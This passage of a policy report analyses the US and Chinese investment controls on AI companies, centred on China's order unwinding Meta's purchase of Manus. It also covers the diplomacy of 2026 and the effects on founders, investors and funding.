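This argument is much weaker. No test in the rule depends on where a company keeps its data, and Cayman registration does not remove a company's other connections to China. In April 2025 the founders had not yet moved to Singapore, so they were probably still managing the business from China. The company probably also met the ownership test, because the founders, who were Chinese citizens, and the earlier investors, who were mainly Chinese, likely still held most of the shares. Moving to Singapore would not have changed the founders' citizenship.

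Manus probably counted as Chinese under the rule, because it had to meet only one of the tests and still employed more than 100 people in China that summer. However, the Cayman company's shareholder list is not public, and some of the Chinese venture funds may have had foreign owners or managers.

#### What happened to the inquiry

Neither the Treasury nor Benchmark has announced a result. The Treasury described the Amidi fine as the programme's first and, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), imposed it in July 2026, so it had not fined Benchmark by then. It may have accepted the lawyers' arguments, allowed a late notice or left the matter open. Notices are confidential, so outsiders could not tell.

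Benchmark risked a fine if its lawyers' reading was wrong. The maximum would have been $150 million if Benchmark had supplied the whole $75 million and had a duty to report it.

Meta's purchase in December 2025 was easier to defend under the American rule. Meta's assurances that Manus would have no Chinese owners or operations closely match the rule's exception for buying out all Chinese owners, though Meta has not said that it relied on this exception. The rule therefore makes it easier to buy all of a Chinese-founded AI company than part of it. Chinese officials objected to the complete transfer of a promising company to an American owner, which is the result the exception encourages.

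### The wider rule proposed in October 2026

Congress put the programme on a firmer legal basis on 18 December 2025, 11 days before Meta announced its purchase. The programme had rested on a presidential order, but under the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) only Congress can abolish it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*. The act also requires the Treasury to let investors formally request guidance, which would fix one of the main faults of the current rule.

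The Treasury published its proposal for carrying out the act on 22 October 2026. The biggest change for AI would be the removal of the computing thresholds. Americans could not invest in a covered Chinese company that develops any AI system, and would lose the option of investing and then giving notice, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) notes that the proposal uses the term "super intelligence systems" because President Trump had ordered the government in September to rename AI. The term is misleading because the ban would apply to ordinary AI products as well as the most powerful models.

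Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to separate advanced models from the rest with any single number. It also reports that the new definition includes agent software, robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

| | Rule in force | Proposal of 22 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
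| Sectors | Chips, quantum technology, AI | Also high-performance computing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology |
| AI | Ban or notice, depending on purpose and computing | Ban on investing in developers of any AI system |
| Connection to China | Registration, headquarters, management or ownership | Also the location of main business activities, and control by contract or other means |
| American executives at foreign companies | Must not direct banned deals | Must also report the notifiable deals they direct |
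| Smallest investment covered | No general minimum | More than $50,000 |

The current rule already bans investments in makers of the most powerful supercomputers under its chip provisions. The proposal names Venezuela for as long as Nicolás Maduro is in power, but the Treasury says the country does not meet the definition today, according to Stan. Congress chose five of the sectors, and the Treasury used a power in the act to add biotechnology, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

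Both of Benchmark's arguments would probably fail under the new text. An agent built on other companies' models would count as an AI system, and Chinese founders who could direct the company's management would connect it to China wherever it was registered. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury widened the test for a connection to China to prevent another case like Manus. Benchmark invested in April 2025, the Treasury's inquiry was public by 9 May, and Manus announced its new headquarters in June, so Rhodium has the order of events wrong when it says the Treasury struggled to justify its inquiry after Manus moved to Singapore.

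The change would not apply to Benchmark's earlier investment. The U.S. Treasury says the current rule would continue to govern deals made while it was in force.

The proposal has support in Washington but worries some businesses. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said that capital can speed up military technology as surely as transferring know-how can (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). John Crowley, who heads an American biotechnology association, said "we cannot restrict our way to success". The biotechnology part of the proposal is unusually broad and covers even companies that use biological systems to make medicines or biofuels.

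The public can comment on the rule until 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires the Treasury to finish it by 13 March 2027. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that the act's changes take effect only with the new regulations. The 2025 rule and its thresholds therefore still applied in early December.

#### China's protest

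On 24 October, two days after the proposal appeared, MOFCOM called the changes a discriminatory expansion of limits on investment in China and an abuse of the idea of national security, according to People's Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026). It urged the United States to drop them and reserved the right to respond (*China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions*, 2026).

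The charge of discrimination is partly right, because the proposal applies only to named countries and China is by far the most important of them for technology investors. But the guidance that Chinese regulators reportedly gave to Moonshot and StepFun also singles out one nationality, and no published rule supports it. China's broad use of national security in the Manus case weakens the ministry's second complaint too.

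MOFCOM may have chosen its wording for a legal purpose. It referred to discrimination and "corresponding measures", terms also used in Article 40, the retaliation clause of China's Foreign Investment Law. The ministry did not cite the article, but doing so later could give the limits on American capital a public legal basis, which they now lack.

### Whether China's controls mirror America's

Rhodium Group says China is building its own outbound restrictions in parallel with those of the US. The comparison fits the regulations China introduced in July 2026 well because, like the US rules, they restrict what a country's own investors do abroad. It fits the guidance on American capital and the order against Manus less well.

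The guidance and the American programme can both stop a US fund from buying shares in a Beijing AI company, but they have different aims. The Treasury wants to keep American help away from Chinese developers, while Chinese regulators reportedly want to keep American owners out of sensitive companies. If the company raises money elsewhere, without American contacts and advice, the Treasury does not mind and China gets the result it intended.

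A closer American counterpart to the guidance is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for security risks. Since 2020 CFIUS has been able to review some minority stakes in American companies that work with critical technology or sensitive personal data, but normally only if the investor gets more than shares, such as a board seat or access to technical secrets. The Chinese guidance would apparently cover even a 1% stake with no special rights.

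The three controls also differ in how much an investor can find out beforehand.

| | US outbound rule now in force | China's guidance on US capital | China's security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The American investor | The Chinese company | The foreign investor or the Chinese party |
| Published text | Full regulation, after two rounds of public comment | None | 23 articles |
| Thresholds | Purpose and computing for AI; no general minimum investment | None known | Actual control, in most sectors |
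| Permission | Not needed for lawful deals; some require notice afterwards | Needed before the company takes the money | Needed before closing if the deal is covered |
| Reasons | Published for the rule and for its first fine | None published | None published for Manus |
| Appeal | Federal court | No known route | None; decisions are final |

In 2019 a federal judge in Texas threw out a $2 million penalty that the Treasury had imposed on ExxonMobil under sanctions based on the same emergency powers law as the current US investment rule. The judge found that the Treasury had not given the company fair notice of what was illegal. A Chinese start-up that learned of its duties in a meeting would have a much stronger complaint about lack of notice, but no obvious way to pursue it.

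The American rule is unclear in some cases, as the dispute over Manus shows, but an investor can still read the definitions, get advice and decide whether to take the risk. Lawyers advising an investor on the Chinese guidance would have to start from a news report.

The two governments are moving in opposite directions on computing thresholds. On 16 October MOFCOM proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for export licences on large models. Six days later the Treasury proposed to abandon its own thresholds. The two sets of rules regulate different things, but the Treasury's experience suggests that a fixed threshold may soon cover many more models than intended.

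### Investments that each side would block

The table shows how the controls overlap in particular deals, assuming that the Chinese company has received the guidance Bloomberg described. A deal that needs Beijing's approval counts as blocked until the company obtains it. None of the AI systems is for military or surveillance use.

| Investment | US rule now | US proposal | China | Blocked now by |
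|---|---|---|---|---|
| A California fund buys new shares in a Beijing developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Banned | Banned | Approval needed | Both |
| The same fund buys new shares in a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁴ | Notice | Banned | Approval needed | China |
| The same fund buys new shares in a Beijing company that builds agents on unmodified outside models | Allowed | Banned | Approval needed | China |
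| An American company buys all of a Chinese-founded agent company in Singapore, and every Chinese owner sells | Allowed | Unclear | Prohibited in Manus's case | China |
| An American executive at a Gulf fund with no American money approves an investment in the first developer | Banned for the executive | Banned for the executive | No approval needed | United States |
| The Gulf fund makes that investment without any American taking part in the decision | Allowed | Allowed | No approval needed | Neither |
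| An American buys a small stake in a Chinese AI company on the Hong Kong stock exchange | Allowed | Allowed | Apparently allowed | Neither |

China currently blocks more of these deals than the United States does. If the Treasury adopts its proposal unchanged, both countries will block the second and third deals as well, and an American fund will not be able to buy private shares in a Chinese AI developer even with Beijing's approval.

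The overlap also makes it harder to tell what effect the Chinese guidance has had. Reports on the 2026 funding rounds of Moonshot and StepFun do not show American venture firms taking part. The guidance might be the reason, but funds might also have feared that one of the companies had already trained a model using more than 10²⁵ computational operations, or that American rules would soon tighten.

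Indirect investment is the least clear case. Fund B in the earlier example is managed from Singapore but gets part of its money from American pension funds and endowments. Under US law, each of those investors can comply by committing no more than $2 million, or by getting a contractual promise that the fund won't use that investor's money for covered deals. To keep that promise, Fund B has to buy the Beijing company's shares with other investors' money. If Chinese regulators trace the money, Fund B's records of this could also help the company show them that no American capital was involved, although no Chinese requirement to show this has been published.

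### The Manus order and TikTok

The United States has also reopened a completed purchase of a company with ties to both countries. In November 2017 ByteDance agreed to buy Musical.ly, a short-video app run largely from Shanghai but popular with American teenagers. ByteDance later merged it into TikTok. The companies did not ask CFIUS to clear the deal, and they were not required to at the time. CFIUS opened a review in 2019, and on 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok in the United States.

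Like Meta's purchase of Manus, ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly closed without a security filing. ByteDance and Musical.ly were both registered in the Cayman Islands, so the American government also relied on a connection to its own territory rather than the place of registration. Anyone who thinks China had no right to review the sale of a Singapore company has to explain why the United States could review a deal between two Cayman companies.

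The US claim over ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly rested on the app's large American business at the time. The order prohibited the purchase only as it concerned Musical.ly's US activities. ByteDance had to sell TikTok's US operations and the data of its US users, but could keep the rest of the app. China cancelled the purchase of all of Manus, which had almost no Chinese customers, and based its claim mainly on where engineers had earlier developed the product.

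Trump's order was also far more detailed. It named ByteDance as the buyer and gave it 90 days to sell, with a possible 30-day extension. It required ByteDance to destroy its copies of the American data afterwards and allowed officials to inspect its systems. The public order on Manus contains none of these details. But neither government published its evidence, and Trump's order referred only to "credible evidence" that ByteDance might harm national security.

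Buyers have slightly more protection in US courts than in Chinese ones. A US court cannot overturn the president's decision that a purchase threatens security, and China's position is similar. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the US government must show a buyer the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The case concerned Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon, also without notifying CFIUS beforehand. China's Security Review Measures let the parties explain themselves but do not entitle a buyer to see the evidence.

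ByteDance challenged the TikTok order in November 2020. The court paused the case in 2021 while the Biden administration reconsidered its policy, and the government never enforced the sale. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. ByteDance handed TikTok's US business to a joint venture in January 2026, more than five years after the original order, and kept a stake of just under 20%. Meta gave up Manus in about four months without going to court, while two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China for at least the first part of the process.

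## The Manus decision in US–China diplomacy

The NDRC issued its order on Manus 17 days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 May 2026, during the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The two governments were also observing a trade truce, agreed in South Korea in 2025, that had eased a year-long dispute over tariffs and export controls. Forcing Meta to give up a company it had already paid for could have disrupted the visit, but the White House responded mildly and the summit went ahead as planned.

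### The other AI disputes that April

The sharpest dispute that week was over distillation, the training of one AI model on the answers of another. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns to copy leading American models this way. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the memo as a promise to share information with US developers and coordinate their defences. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would go further by creating a public list of offenders and allowing sanctions on them.

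The complaint came from American AI companies. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Moonshot was therefore under pressure from both governments, since Chinese regulators had reportedly told it to refuse American investment.

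Chinese critics saw the memo as an excuse for more restrictions. A commentary from Fudan University called it part of "a new round of technology controls" and attributed it to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Part of the dispute is over which kinds of distillation are acceptable. The licences of many open models allow developers to train on the models' output, and Kratsios later defended "legitimate" distillation. The United States objected to fake accounts and large-scale copying.

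Bloomberg reported the limits on US capital one day after the memo. The Next Web called the timing "not accidental" and described the two announcements as a 24-hour escalation. But regulators had already instructed Moonshot and StepFun by the time Bloomberg published, so to respond to the memo they would have had to agree on a policy and instruct both companies within about a day, which is very unlikely. They may have been reacting to earlier American accusations or investment limits, but no source reports this.

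In a longer-running dispute, the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in April the House was advancing bills to tighten the controls, as Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) noted. The White House, however, had reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to a group of Chinese companies. Those companies then paused their orders on guidance from the Chinese government, according to Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business*. Chinese officials were thus discouraging purchases of American chips while objecting to American limits on selling them, which is consistent if the aim is to depend less on American suppliers.

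Some American lawmakers also objected to US companies using Chinese models. On 29 April, two days after the Manus order, two House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, why they chose such models and what contact they had with the developers. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the committees also wanted the employees responsible to attend a briefing in person.

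China's complaint about investment was more general. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian defended China's review of Manus and, in the same commentary, accused "certain countries" of using security reviews to hold back other countries' AI industries.

### The response in Washington

On 27 April the White House spokesperson Kush Desai said the administration would keep defending America's technology sector "against undue foreign interference of any sort", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The quoted sentence does not name China, Meta or Manus, and it contains no demand or threat. Geopolitechs was narrowly wrong, then, to write that neither the White House nor any US agency had issued a statement on the order.

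Geopolitechs suggested that US officials found it hard to protest because many people in Washington had never liked the deal. There is good evidence of this unease, but most of it concerns Benchmark's 2025 investment in Manus. Senator John Cornyn objected when the funding round became public, and SiliconANGLE reported that this prompted the Treasury's inquiry. Some American investors were also hostile. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that the investment "makes zero sense", and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund called Benchmark's partners "assets to China", according to Semafor.

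An American official could have disliked Benchmark's stake and still welcomed Meta's purchase, since it moved Chinese engineers' work into an American company. Unease about Benchmark's investment therefore explains the lack of enthusiasm for Meta's case better than it explains the near-silence.

The approaching summit is probably a better explanation. Trump wanted China to buy aircraft and farm goods and to ease its limits on rare earths, the metals that many advanced industries need. A public fight over Manus could have made those deals harder to get. By the next day, Meta was also reportedly preparing to comply, which left the administration little to defend. No official has confirmed either reason.

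Trump had been more open about an earlier dispute. In 2025 he welcomed a plan by the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison to sell dozens of ports for $23 billion to a group led by the American investment firm BlackRock. Chinese officials criticised the plan. KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report, treats the ports sale and the Manus acquisition as cases of China challenging cross-border deals.

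### Why the order came when it did

The NDRC has not explained the timing of its decision. Common explanations are that China wanted leverage at the summit, that a review begun in January had simply finished, and that the government wanted to warn Chinese founders. All three could be partly true, but different evidence would support each.

#### Leverage for the summit

If Chinese officials meant to use the Manus decision as leverage, they would probably link it to something they wanted from the United States. The case might also have appeared in the summit's results, or the NDRC might have relaxed the order after an American concession.

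There is no visible sign that China used the decision as a bargaining chip. Meta cut Manus off from its data systems about two weeks after the summit, and Manus was independent again by 1 September, before Xi visited Washington. The form of the decision also makes bargaining seem less likely. A pending review would have been more useful to Chinese negotiators, because they could have offered to approve the purchase. The NDRC instead issued a prohibition that nobody could appeal, which made a later approval embarrassing.

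The lack of a public deadline left some room for a deal, and the NDRC could have eased its terms privately. But the timing, close to the summit, is almost the only evidence for this explanation. The law firm O'Melveny called the timing "hardly accidental", but it was referring to the wider competition over AI, not the summit.

The guidance on US capital would have made a better bargaining chip than the Manus decision, because regulators could withdraw it without reversing a published decision. There is no report that they offered to do so.

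#### The end of a review

If the review procedure determined the date of the order, the order should fall near a time limit or follow a recognisable last step. The sequence of events fits this explanation reasonably well. The commerce ministry announced an inquiry in January, the NDRC questioned the founders in March, and some Chinese investors were reportedly discussing how to undo the deal before the order came, according to The Decoder.

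The time limits did not require a decision by 27 April, however. The three stages of a security review can take 105 working days, and about 70 had passed since the ministry's statement of 8 January, allowing for public holidays. If the review instead began when NDRC officials met the companies in mid-March, only about 30 working days had passed, half the time allowed for the final stage alone. Even counting from January, the office could have waited until after the summit without exceeding its limits.

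January may also be the wrong starting point, because no agency has announced when the security review began. The inquiry explains why a decision was likely in the first half of 2026, but not why the NDRC chose late April.

Officials may have wanted to settle the matter before the leaders met so that Trump could not ask Xi to approve the purchase. In that case, the summit would have influenced the timing of the decision, but Manus would not have been a bargaining chip. This explanation fits the known facts, but there is no direct evidence for it.

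#### A warning to founders

Chinese authorities acted as a government would if it wanted to warn other companies. The review office published the order although it did not have to, and state media ran commentaries the same day explaining its lesson. Authorities also took similar steps with the outbound investment regulations, which the cabinet had just approved, and the guidance on US capital.

Many outside observers thought the order was aimed at more than Manus. Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026) argued that it was really about "the future Manuses" rather than Manus itself. Trivium China (2026) thought the message was also for American investors, and summed it up as "Keep your hands off our AI companies." If accurate, the report that Xi's National Security Commission had called the sale "conspiratorial" supports this reading, because a plot to hollow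 out China's technology base would be a concern well beyond one company.

A warning would have worked in February or June too, so this explanation accounts for the order's publicity and severity better than its date. The spring fundraising partly explains the date, because a warning was most useful before Moonshot and similar companies accepted American money. Of the three explanations, the warning has the most evidence and summit leverage has the least.

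### What the May summit produced

Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment where the two governments would discuss "investment-related issues", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). China also approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, prorated for 2026.

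The fact sheet does not mention Manus, and there is no public evidence that Trump raised it, though he may have done so privately. The fact sheet records American complaints about other Chinese restrictions, including those on the sale of equipment and technology for processing rare earths. It would probably have included Manus if the White House had considered it a priority.

The Board of Investment was the obvious place to discuss both Manus and the approval requirement for US capital, but the summit left almost everything about it undecided. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that officials still had to work out the details of both the trade and investment boards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026). The fact sheet describes the investment board as a forum and mentions no power to reopen a decision by the NDRC or the Treasury.

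The fact sheet also leaves out AI, although Trump and Xi discussed it. They agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Sinolytics found no clear plan for chip export controls in either government's account. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* reported that the two accounts also differed over commercial details and rare earths. However, the White House adopted Xi's phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability", which supports the view that the administration wanted a calm meeting more than a confrontation over one company.

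### Xi's visit to Washington and the AI talks

The distillation dispute returned in July, this time over a specific company. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, but said it still supported models whose developers publish their weights. The accusation gave American funds a new reason to avoid Moonshot, even if Chinese regulators allowed them to invest.

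Preparations for the AI talks continued anyway. Chinese commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). They cited the AI partnerships China had made with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. The American agenda covered the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property.

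US and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks shortly before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the visit, including a regular AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides also arranged to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

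The two governments differed over what to call AI. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term, and Xinhua's list still used "AI".

The list does not mention Manus or American investment in Chinese AI. It names the Board of Trade, but any investment board would fall under "other mechanisms". The stated subjects of the AI dialogue are the risks and benefits of the technology, so it was not designed for ownership disputes either. By then Manus had been independent for more than three weeks, which left American negotiators little to ask for in the Manus case.

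### The truce from October to December

The truce was due to expire on 10 November, but the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027 at the time of Xi's visit. Within weeks, on 16 October, China published its draft export list. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said the move showed how fragile the truce was and that the United States might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network.

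The Treasury proposed its wider investment rules six days later, and China protested. In December 2025, Congress had ordered the Treasury to write new rules, and the Treasury could not have drafted such a long regulation in six days. But the timing looks like the retaliation Cutler had predicted, and the Treasury may have chosen the date with China in mind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was responsible for those rules and also promoted the AI dialogue. On 10 November he said the two governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and would be able to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government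 had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. Trump said he and Xi had talked about AI, among other things. In its account of the meeting, China did not mention the truce or chip controls, and promised an action plan for the relationship without giving details or dates.

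A new American rule limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, which had concerned the House committees in April. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that China saw such moves as "a natural part of the relationship" and would keep its own promises step by step. Both governments had similarly taken hostile steps on AI in April, within weeks of a friendly summit.

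In early December the truce still had no extension beyond 10 January. Trump and Xi were likely to discuss an extension at the Group of 20 summit in Miami later that month, their fourth meeting of the year. Shen did not expect "very big progress" there.

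## What the controls have changed for founders, investors and buyers

Nobody has yet measured most of the effects that lawyers and journalists attribute to China's two controls. The most detailed investment data end on 12 June 2026, seven weeks after Bloomberg reported the guidance on American capital. Evidence about founders comes mainly from interviews, and evidence about buyers from law firms' predictions. American investment rules and a strong market for Hong Kong listings could also explain several of the changes.

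### Founders

The clearest named case is MiroMind, an AI start-up founded by the online gaming billionaire Chen Tianqiao. It employs more than 60 scientists in places including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle. In March, Chinese officials warned Chen's team against moving technology out of the country unilaterally, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus*. MiroMind then separated its Chinese and American businesses, banned staff from sharing information or code across the border, and minimised transfers of people, data and assets. Chen compared this to "cutting off our own limbs", but said it had resolved the issue.

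MiroMind later suspended its services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*. A warning meant to keep technology in China may have helped push a company out of the Chinese market. The suspension affects customers, however, and does not show that MiroMind closed its research in China. Chen is also an unusual founder who has lived abroad for 16 years and put $100 million into the company, so he could afford to run two separate businesses. A start-up with 15 engineers could not easily split them into teams that never see each other's code.

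*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from around the time of the May summit, makes the much broader claim that founders are cancelling moves abroad, acquisitions and plans to raise American or European money. It names no founder or company that has done so.

Large Chinese companies were still expanding in Singapore in June. Ang (2026) reported in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that Tencent had increased its investment there and that Chinese technology companies were offering AI researchers with doctorates $150,000 to $273,000 a year. But Beijing accepts expansion by companies that keep their headquarters in China, as these do, so their hiring is weak evidence of whether a start-up feels free to leave.

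An executive at Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects web data, told Ang that researchers at some of its Chinese customers could not leave China without telling the government. This account is second-hand, but it fits the scattered reports of travel limits. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元* (2026), reported on 8 October that the authorities had lifted the best-known of these limits, the exit restriction on Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong.

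#### Staying in China

Founders may also stay because their prospects at home have improved. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), an opinion article, argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities in China than in Silicon Valley. Its main example is Yang Zhilin, who turned down American employers after finishing a doctorate in the United States in 2019, seven years before the controls, and later founded Moonshot.

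Founders had also begun to give up offshore structures before 2026. Han Kun (2026) analysed about 250 private investments that it helped clients complete in 2025 and found that purely domestic ownership structures were still becoming more common. Someone who registers an ordinary Chinese company today may be following that trend or preparing for a Hong Kong listing, rather than reacting to the Manus case.

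#### Leaving earlier

Founders might instead leave China sooner. Bloomberg warned that the pressure could drive those who want foreign customers to abandon their Chinese operations, but there is no published comparison of how many Chinese founders registered companies abroad before and after April.

Registering abroad from the start would solve only part of the problem. Lin explained in 2025 that a Singapore headquarters spares foreign venture funds the complications of a Chinese one, and that remains true. But if regulators look at where engineers did the work, China could still block the sale of a Singapore company whose product was built in Shanghai. To avoid that risk, the founder would have to build the product abroad as well. Singapore has not offered such companies protection from China either. The minister Chee Hong Tat said Singapore respects the security concerns of both China and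 the United States, according to China Economic Review.

American rules push founders in the same direction. According to Morgan Lewis, pension funds and endowments have questioned venture funds about their exposure to China since the US investment limits took effect in January 2025, and the venture funds have told Chinese-founded companies to restructure. Some contracts require key staff to leave China or the company to stop serving Chinese customers, so a start-up that closes its Beijing office may be doing so to meet an American investor's terms. Other contracts make the company buy back the investor's shares if a regulator intervenes.

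### Investors

The best figures come from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. They show foreign investors taking part in a larger share of Chinese deals in 2026. The table combines data from *2026 APAC Private Capital Outlook* (Tan, Tng and George, 2026) and *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026).

| Deals with at least one foreign investor | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 data run to |
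|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all Chinese venture investment, by value | 25.8% | 47.7% | 12 June |
| Share of all Chinese venture deals, by number | 6.7% | 10.3% | 12 June |
| Share of Chinese AI investment, by value | 7.1% | 21.6% | 12 April |
| Share of Chinese AI deals, by number | 1.7% | 2.9% | 12 April |

These figures cannot show what effect the guidance had. The AI data end 12 days before Bloomberg's report, and about 70% of the period covered by the wider data also came before it. Both sets of figures include investors from all foreign countries, not just the US. PitchBook also counts the full value of any deal that a foreign investor joined, so a $10 million investment from Singapore in a $1 billion round would add $1 billion to the total. The data do make it unlikely that foreign investors had abandoned China before the controls.

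The AI percentages may also be mislabeled. PitchBook presents them as shares of AI investment, but that would mean foreign investors were far less active in AI than in other sectors in 2025, which is hard to believe. If they are really shares of all venture investment, deals with a foreign investor made up about 36% of Chinese AI investment that year (7.1% divided by AI's 19.6% share of the total).

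The funds that make these investments now rely more on Chinese money. Yuan funds accounted for about 90% of the money Chinese private funds raised in 2026, and investors from Greater China made 85% of the commitments. American commitments were slightly higher than in 2025 but far below their historical level. The shift toward Chinese money began before the guidance. Tan and colleagues had already cited a sharp fall in American commitments when they predicted it in December 2025.

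Dollar investors have also been selling. In May the Chinese venture firm HSG completed a $3 billion continuation fund, which takes over holdings from an older fund so that the older fund's investors can cash out. Its main asset is part of HSG's stake in ByteDance. A news headline that Tan and colleagues cite describes American investors as leaving. The reported limits on sales of ByteDance shares to Americans could lead them to leave, but a deal this large usually takes months to arrange, so HSG had probably started before April. Continuation funds were also already becoming more common, with 12 such sales in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025, compared with three in 2024.

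### Whether Chinese AI will run short of money

Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, calls a shortage of money the biggest threat to the next generation of Chinese AI companies. Yap cites Boston Consulting Group figures showing that American AI companies raised more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026, and Chinese ones barely a tenth of that. PitchBook's figures for Chinese AI from 2023 to April 2026 give a similar total, $38.4 billion. Yap adds that memory chips and skilled staff are becoming more expensive and that profits are a long way off. Yap works for EquitiesFirst, which lends money against shares, and so has a commercial interest in persuading founders to look beyond venture capital.

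The funding gap with the United States existed before the controls, and much of it comes from a few giant American rounds. US companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and deals of at least $100 million made up over 81% of that, according to Axios (2026).

A better test is how much money Chinese companies could lose if American investors left. Chinese AI deals that included a foreign investor were worth about $750 million in 2025 if PitchBook's label is right, or $3.8 billion if the percentages refer to all venture investment. Americans supplied only part of either sum. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek alone closed a $7.4 billion round in June 2026, nearly twice the higher figure. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun together raised about $15 billion in a few months around and after the guidance, more than PitchBook recorded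 for all of Chinese AI in 2025.

This estimate leaves out what could be a substantial amount of American money that reaches start-ups through Chinese-run funds. PitchBook's records also have errors or gaps. They list a $700 million DeepSeek deal in August 2025, although Dina reports that the company had never taken outside money before this year's round.

The replacement money has several sources:

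- **The state.** Government-linked investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018. In May, Fortune (2026) cited reports that China's national chip fund would lead DeepSeek's round.
- **Chinese companies.** In October, DeepSeek was raising at least another $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Tencent also joined the Manus round that month, the first since the buyback, as Stenlund (2026), in *Efter stoppad Meta-affär*, noted.
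- **Public shareholders.** Four Chinese AI and chip companies raised $2.4 billion between them by listing in Hong Kong within eight days in January. Foreigners, including Americans, can generally buy such shares.

Much of this money goes to companies that are already successful. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, and Yap says state funds tend to prefer later-stage companies. A start-up like Manus in early 2025, with a promising product and foreign customers, would probably feel the loss of American investors most. There are signs that early-stage funding is recovering. New Chinese venture funds registered 154 billion yuan ($22.8 billion) in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

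The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that the controls will leave China's leading developers short of funding. The claim is plausible but unproven for young companies, because their funding had fallen by more than two-thirds before the controls existed.

### Buyers

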